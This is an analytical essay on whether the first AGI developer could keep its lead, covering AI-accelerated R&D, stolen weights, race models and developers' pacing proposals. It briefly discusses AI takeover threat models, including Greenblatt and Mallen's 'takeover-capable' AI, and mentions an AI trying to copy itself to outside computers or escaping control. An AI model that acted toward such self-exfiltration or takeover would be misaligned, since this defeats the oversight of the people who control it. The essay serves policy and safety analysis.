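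The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

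According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

All of this applies to well-defined tasks, and nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work. The main conclusion is also harder to trust because outsiders can't check it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic apparently believes that it knows things its rivals don't, and that sharing them would help those rivals catch up.

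The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased models make the faster trend clear. A follower that judges the leader by its products may therefore underestimate the gap.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Cotra (2026), who didn't take part in the assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the true effect on researchers is much larger,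 perhaps tenfold.

Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if the growth of compute hasn't sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments haven't sped up, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up.

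If she is right, Anthropic's case supports both sides of the argument about compute. AI is speeding up AI research, as the feedback loop requires. But researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, as one would expect if experiments and training runs hold them back.

A twofold speed-up wouldn't protect the leader from a rich follower for long. In the worked example, a follower that waits a year and then works at ten times real time catches up after 14 months if the leader works at real time. If the leader works twice as fast, the follower needs almost 16 months. The follower needs 14 and a half months if the leader works at 1.3 times real time, the low end of METR's range, and 18 months if the leader works at 3 times real time, the high end.

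Followers can speed up too, because they can use the AI models that Anthropic and others sell. The leader gains an advantage only from what its unreleased models and secret methods add to that.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

Being ahead for a while matters little unless the leader can use the time to make sure that nobody ever catches up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

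Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how long the lead was compared with the takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before any rival begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that even a slow takeoff, spread over years, could give someone a decisive advantage. If technology advances much faster than it does now, the same lead in time becomes a bigger lead in technology. For example, the best air force of 1945 would easily have beaten the best of 1920. If technology moved ten times as fast, a lead of two and a half years would give the same advantage. Secrecy could widen the gap further.

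People who expect gradual progress, such as Christiano, think that before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, several developers will have slightly weaker ones. They expect companies and armies to be using those weaker systems by then, so the leader would face a world that already has powerful AI. It would also have to beat all its rivals together. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't come to dominate the world, although it had few bombs at first and may not have wanted to try.

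Many small improvements can still add up to a decisive advantage if the leader makes them before anyone follows. If software quality doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader's software only twice as good as its closest rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's software 64 times as good, while a two-month lead makes it only four times as good. Gradual progress is therefore reassuring only if rivals stay close behind or software keeps improving slowly.

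Whether the leader can stay ahead also depends a lot on whether it can do this quietly. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, perhaps with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. They ask whether a developer could build one without first using AI to increase the world's production of computing power more than tenfold. If not, the leader would need new chip factories, which take years to build. Everyone would see how powerful its AI was, and suppliers such as ASML could demand a say in how the leader used it.

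Greenblatt and Mallen think leading developers would probably not need such a build-out. They put the chance that it could be skipped at about 75%, assuming that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, and the chance that it actually would be skipped at about 60%. A skeptic who replied to their post points out that AI has so far advanced by scaling up hardware, spending and algorithms together, and sees no reason why algorithms should suddenly outpace the other two.

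Another reader objected to the definition, arguing that if nobody else could ever build powerful AI, a leading company or a large country might already have a 25% chance of eventually taking over. A decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on how capable the followers are. An AI that would let its owner dominate a defenseless world may achieve very little against rivals with AIs that are almost as good.

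### Stolen weights and leaked ideas

A leader can also lose its lead through theft. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that competitors, governments or large terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of leading developers' best models. Similarly, the Soviet Union based its first atomic bomb closely on an American design that spies had passed on.

Stolen weights give a follower the leader's current system as soon as it has the chips and software to run it, but they don't show how to train the next one. In the formula, they provide a single value of p. A leaked idea improves f, because the follower can use it in every system it trains from then on, whatever its budget, though it still has to train those systems itself.

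The software feedback loop makes stolen weights go out of date quickly. If the leader's software doubles in quality every month, weights stolen three months ago are an eighth as good as the latest ones. A thief with ten times the leader's compute could still do slightly more research than the leader. Weights stolen six months ago would be only a 64th as good, and ten times the compute wouldn't come close to making up the difference.

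But if the stolen system can do AI research, the thief can use it to build better successors, starting a feedback loop of its own with more chips than the leader has. One well-timed theft might then be enough to catch up. This would be the strongest case for the old argument that rivals with more computing power could quickly catch up, because the follower would have both the recipe and the hardware.

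Ideas are probably harder to keep secret than weights. The weights are a very large file that a developer can keep on a few well-guarded computers, but an employee can explain an important idea in a short conversation. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe that since leading developers stopped publishing their methods, efficiency improvements have spread mainly through people changing jobs. If AGIs took over most of the research, fewer people might know the details, and fewer ideas might spread this way.

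Eth and Davidson suggest that developers commit to strict safeguards before AI pushes software progress past some threshold, such as five times its recent pace. These safeguards include security that could stop both government hackers and an AI trying to copy itself to outside computers. Such measures would probably slow the leader down, because researchers who can't freely share results have to repeat some of each other's work. The leader might be reluctant to accept even a small delay at the start of a feedback loop, although that is when a theft would help its rivals most.

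## What a short lead does to the incentive to race

Developers have to choose how fast to move before anyone knows how long the first AGI's lead will last, so they act on what they expect. A company that thinks its rivals are a few weeks behind might skip a safety test that it would run if it thought it had a year's lead. Or it might decide that an advantage it will soon have to share isn't worth much risk.

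### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between safety and speed mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

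A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can match its score only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the follower gives up instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. So the follower has no reason to compete as long as

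s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and causes a disaster 40% of the time. To compete, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Giving up has the same expected payoff, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader took any more care, the follower would do better by competing.

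With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity is 1, the chance is 70%. These figures show why a short lead is dangerous in this model, where the leader can be careful only to the extent that it is ahead. They aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure c or e.

### What the teams know about each other

Real teams know less than this. Armstrong and colleagues assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. They then calculate the chance of disaster when each of n teams makes its best choice given what the others do.

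| What teams know | Chance of disaster | Formula applies when µ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | en |
| Only their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | e |

Above those values of µ the risk keeps falling, and in the top row it is zero. Some examples:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
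|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. This is because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions.

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

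The leading companies have fairly similar hardware and methods, so a few weeks saved on testing could decide which of them is first. If money and chips decided who builds AGI, as the old argument suggests, µ would be large, because a follower can't make up for a missing data center by skipping tests.

In the model, the race ends when the first team builds AGI, so a team that comes second can't buy more hardware and overtake the winner. If it could, winning would be worth less and losing would be less frightening, so e would be lower. A short lead before AGI reduces Δ, while the prospect of a short lead after AGI reduces e. If both fall by half, Δ/e stays the same and the leader is exactly as careful as before.

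### Why racing might gain little

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is mostly about the second effect. It starts from the common view that a country should try to build AGI before its rivals, then changes the payoffs in two steps. The table gives the payoffs to one of two countries.

| What happens | Common view | After counting the dangers of a race | If winning brings less power |
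|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The common view is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The first change to this view accounts for the risk of catastrophe, including an AI escaping control and one country starting a war to keep the other from getting AGI.

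The second change depends on leads being short. AGI might bring a decisive strategic advantage only if its owner is many steps ahead. To prevent that, rivals can steal the model, sabotage a data center or attack it with missiles. AI companies' security against theft is at about level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five keeps out a determined, well-funded state.

Even in the last column, racing never leaves a country worse off. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore also needs the paper's claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

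Suppose the rival will certainly race if this country does, and will race with probability p if it doesn't. Racing then has a payoff of 1 and holding back has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p), so restraint is better if p is below two-thirds. With the payoffs of the common view, p would have to be below one-third. The paper warns against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs, so these thresholds are only an illustration. Still, doubts about the race make restraint sensible against a rival much more likely to race than the common view would allow.

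Whether p is low is a factual question. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that countries weren't yet racing to AGI, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

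The argument that a short lead reduces the incentive to race is weaker for companies than for countries. A country that fears domination has less reason to race if the winner's advantage won't last, but a company can earn a lot of money from being ahead for three months. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' cash. Short leads haven't been enough to calm this race, since the leaders' spending on compute has kept growing fast even though rivals have stayed within months of them since 2023.

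### Whether the leader has time for safety

People who worry about the first effect draw the opposite conclusion. If rivals are close behind, the leader can't spend months on safety and has to run its AGI on as much hardware as it can get. Followers will invest heavily as soon as they hear that AGI is possible.

The worked example from the first section can test this. The leader is six months ahead, and the follower works at ten times real time once it has its hardware. The table shows when the follower catches up, depending on what the leader does in the meantime.

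| Follower's delay | Leader stops completely | Half its effort goes to safety | Leader works at real time | Leader scales up fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 days | 19 days | 20 days | 5 weeks |
| 8 months | 8.6 months | 9.1 months | 9.6 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 12.6 months | 13.3 months | 14 months | 25 months |

A leader that would otherwise work at real time gives up very little by being careful. If the follower needs a year to get its hardware, the leader can put half its effort into safety and lose only about three weeks of its lead. The leader loses more against a weaker follower. If the follower works at only twice real time, the same choice brings the catch-up date forward from 30 months to 20, though 20 months is still a lot of time to use.

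Scaling up, by contrast, gains the leader 11 months against a follower with a year's delay, but only about two weeks against one that can start immediately. So the leader has the most to gain from scaling up when followers are slow, which is also when it has the most time for safety. At least in this example, a short lead weakens the incentive to scale up at once, contrary to the claim that it forces the leader to do so.

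The leader could also scale up fivefold and use four-fifths of its total output for safety research, while its other work continued at the same pace as before. This assumes that its AGI is good at safety research and that people can trust the results.

*Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons for doubt. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less from it. And some precautions are slow however capable the AI is, because legislatures have to debate laws and countries have to negotiate treaties. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if a developer isn't prepared to stop when a model fails them.

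Followers' spending seems to produce results more slowly than the argument assumes. Google took about a year to answer ChatGPT with Gemini Ultra, and a follower that orders chips today waits most of a year for them.

Anthropic has given some evidence that a company near the front can slow down. In November 2026 it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over a rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

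But it delays only one training run, and Anthropic could continue other research in the meantime. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports a more lasting commitment by Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### If the leader keeps its success secret

A follower that hasn't heard of the first AGI has no special reason to order chips for one. In the worked example, a leader that works at real time and stays silent for six months is 12 months ahead when the news gets out. The follower's year-long wait for chips starts only then, so it catches up after almost 21 months instead of 14.

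Secrecy also makes the leader more careful if its rival is close and less careful if its rival is far behind. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 1. A team with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.45. If it knew its rival's capability was 0.6, it would lower its safety to 0.3, and if it knew its rival's was only 0.2, it would raise its safety to 0.7.

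A leader that kept its AGI secret couldn't sell it openly, so it would have less money for chips, and outsiders couldn't check its precautions.

Secrecy is most dangerous between countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. Some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, but a government that fears a first strike may act before it knows whether they are right. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack such projects. If a country hides its work, a rival is more likely to bomb a data center by mistake.

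OpenAI recently published some of its internal measurements. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand," but he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

In the race model, this kind of openness can lower or raise the risk. When each team already knows its own capability, revealing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the second row of the examples and raises it from 33% to 42% in the third. But the calculation assumes that teams choose separately, and Armstrong and colleagues note that an agreement could lead to a safer result. It's hard to see how rivals could agree on limits without knowing roughly how capable the others are.

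### Whether early spending keeps a race slow

Sandberg's reasoning about the second premise suggests another way to avoid a sudden race. If AGI arriving later would bring a large hardware overhang, perhaps developers should spend heavily now. They would then reach AGI while running it still took nearly all the hardware they could afford, so neither the leader nor its followers could suddenly speed it up.

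McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, agrees that an overhang could make AI more dangerous. Past spending also fits part of the claim, since developers have used up most of the room they had in 2020 for larger training runs.

But their orders also led to a lot of new hardware that remains after each training run. So early spending leaves less room for a bigger training run but more chips for running copies.

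Which of these matters more depends on what kind of system the first AGI is. If it's a scaled-up language model that is expensive to train and run, early spending reduces the overhang. If Byrnes is right and it runs on a single gaming chip, every data center built before it arrives makes the overhang larger.

Early spending can also speed up the race. GPT-4 and ChatGPT led Google's managers to build something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks a company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards when it is the leader, but acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field."

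Reaching AGI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by about one percentage point. If so, spending that brings AGI forward by two years is worth it only if it lowers existential risk by more than two points in other ways. A smaller overhang or an aligned superintelligence that protects people from other dangers might do that, but nobody has measured either effect. His estimate is also very uncertain.

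A reasonable reply is that time is more useful at some stages than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are strong enough to do so. On this view, developers should reach capable models fairly soon and then slow down. But that works only if they do slow down, and by then they'll have expensive hardware to pay for and rivals a few months behind.

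### What developers have promised and proposed

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

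OpenAI gives something up by making this promise only if it could otherwise have caught up. The promise therefore relies on the second, third and fourth premises: that the leader hasn't used all the available money, that others can learn the recipe, and that they can get compute quickly. The trigger is also designed for a case where one project is clearly ahead. When leads last a few months, several companies could pass a two-year threshold at almost the same time, and the charter doesn't specify which of them should help the others.

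OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the promise to step aside for a rival. But the principles the company published in April 2026 leave it out and imply that OpenAI will put being competitive first if necessary, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training.

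Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could also game the loss measure or shift effort to reinforcement learning.

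The first premise, that more hardware makes a working system faster or better, suggests another problem. With more hardware, a developer that had reached the limit could still run more or faster copies of its model without changing the model's loss.

A limit of this kind makes the fifth premise true by agreement, because the leader stops pulling away and the others catch up. The limit is safe only if the second, third and fourth premises are false for everyone outside the agreement. In the worked example, an outsider six months behind would take 12.6 months to pass a leader that had stopped if it needed a year to get its hardware, or 18 days if it already had the hardware.

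Amodei's plan deals with outsiders partly by keeping American controls on chip exports to China, so that the fourth premise stays false there. He also wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such self-improvement is the main way a leader could pull away and make the fifth premise false.

A speed limit that slows everyone in the same proportion keeps the leader in front, whereas a capability limit lets the others catch up. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic prefers speed limits and OpenAI prefers capability limits, which fits each company's interests but doesn't make either proposal wrong.

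The White House has asked for less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

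Any agreement to slow down may also be illegal. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

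The complaint makes most sense if the third and fourth premises hold, because a company that slowed down alone would soon lose its customers to rivals that had caught up. Only an agreement could then keep all the companies slow. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.
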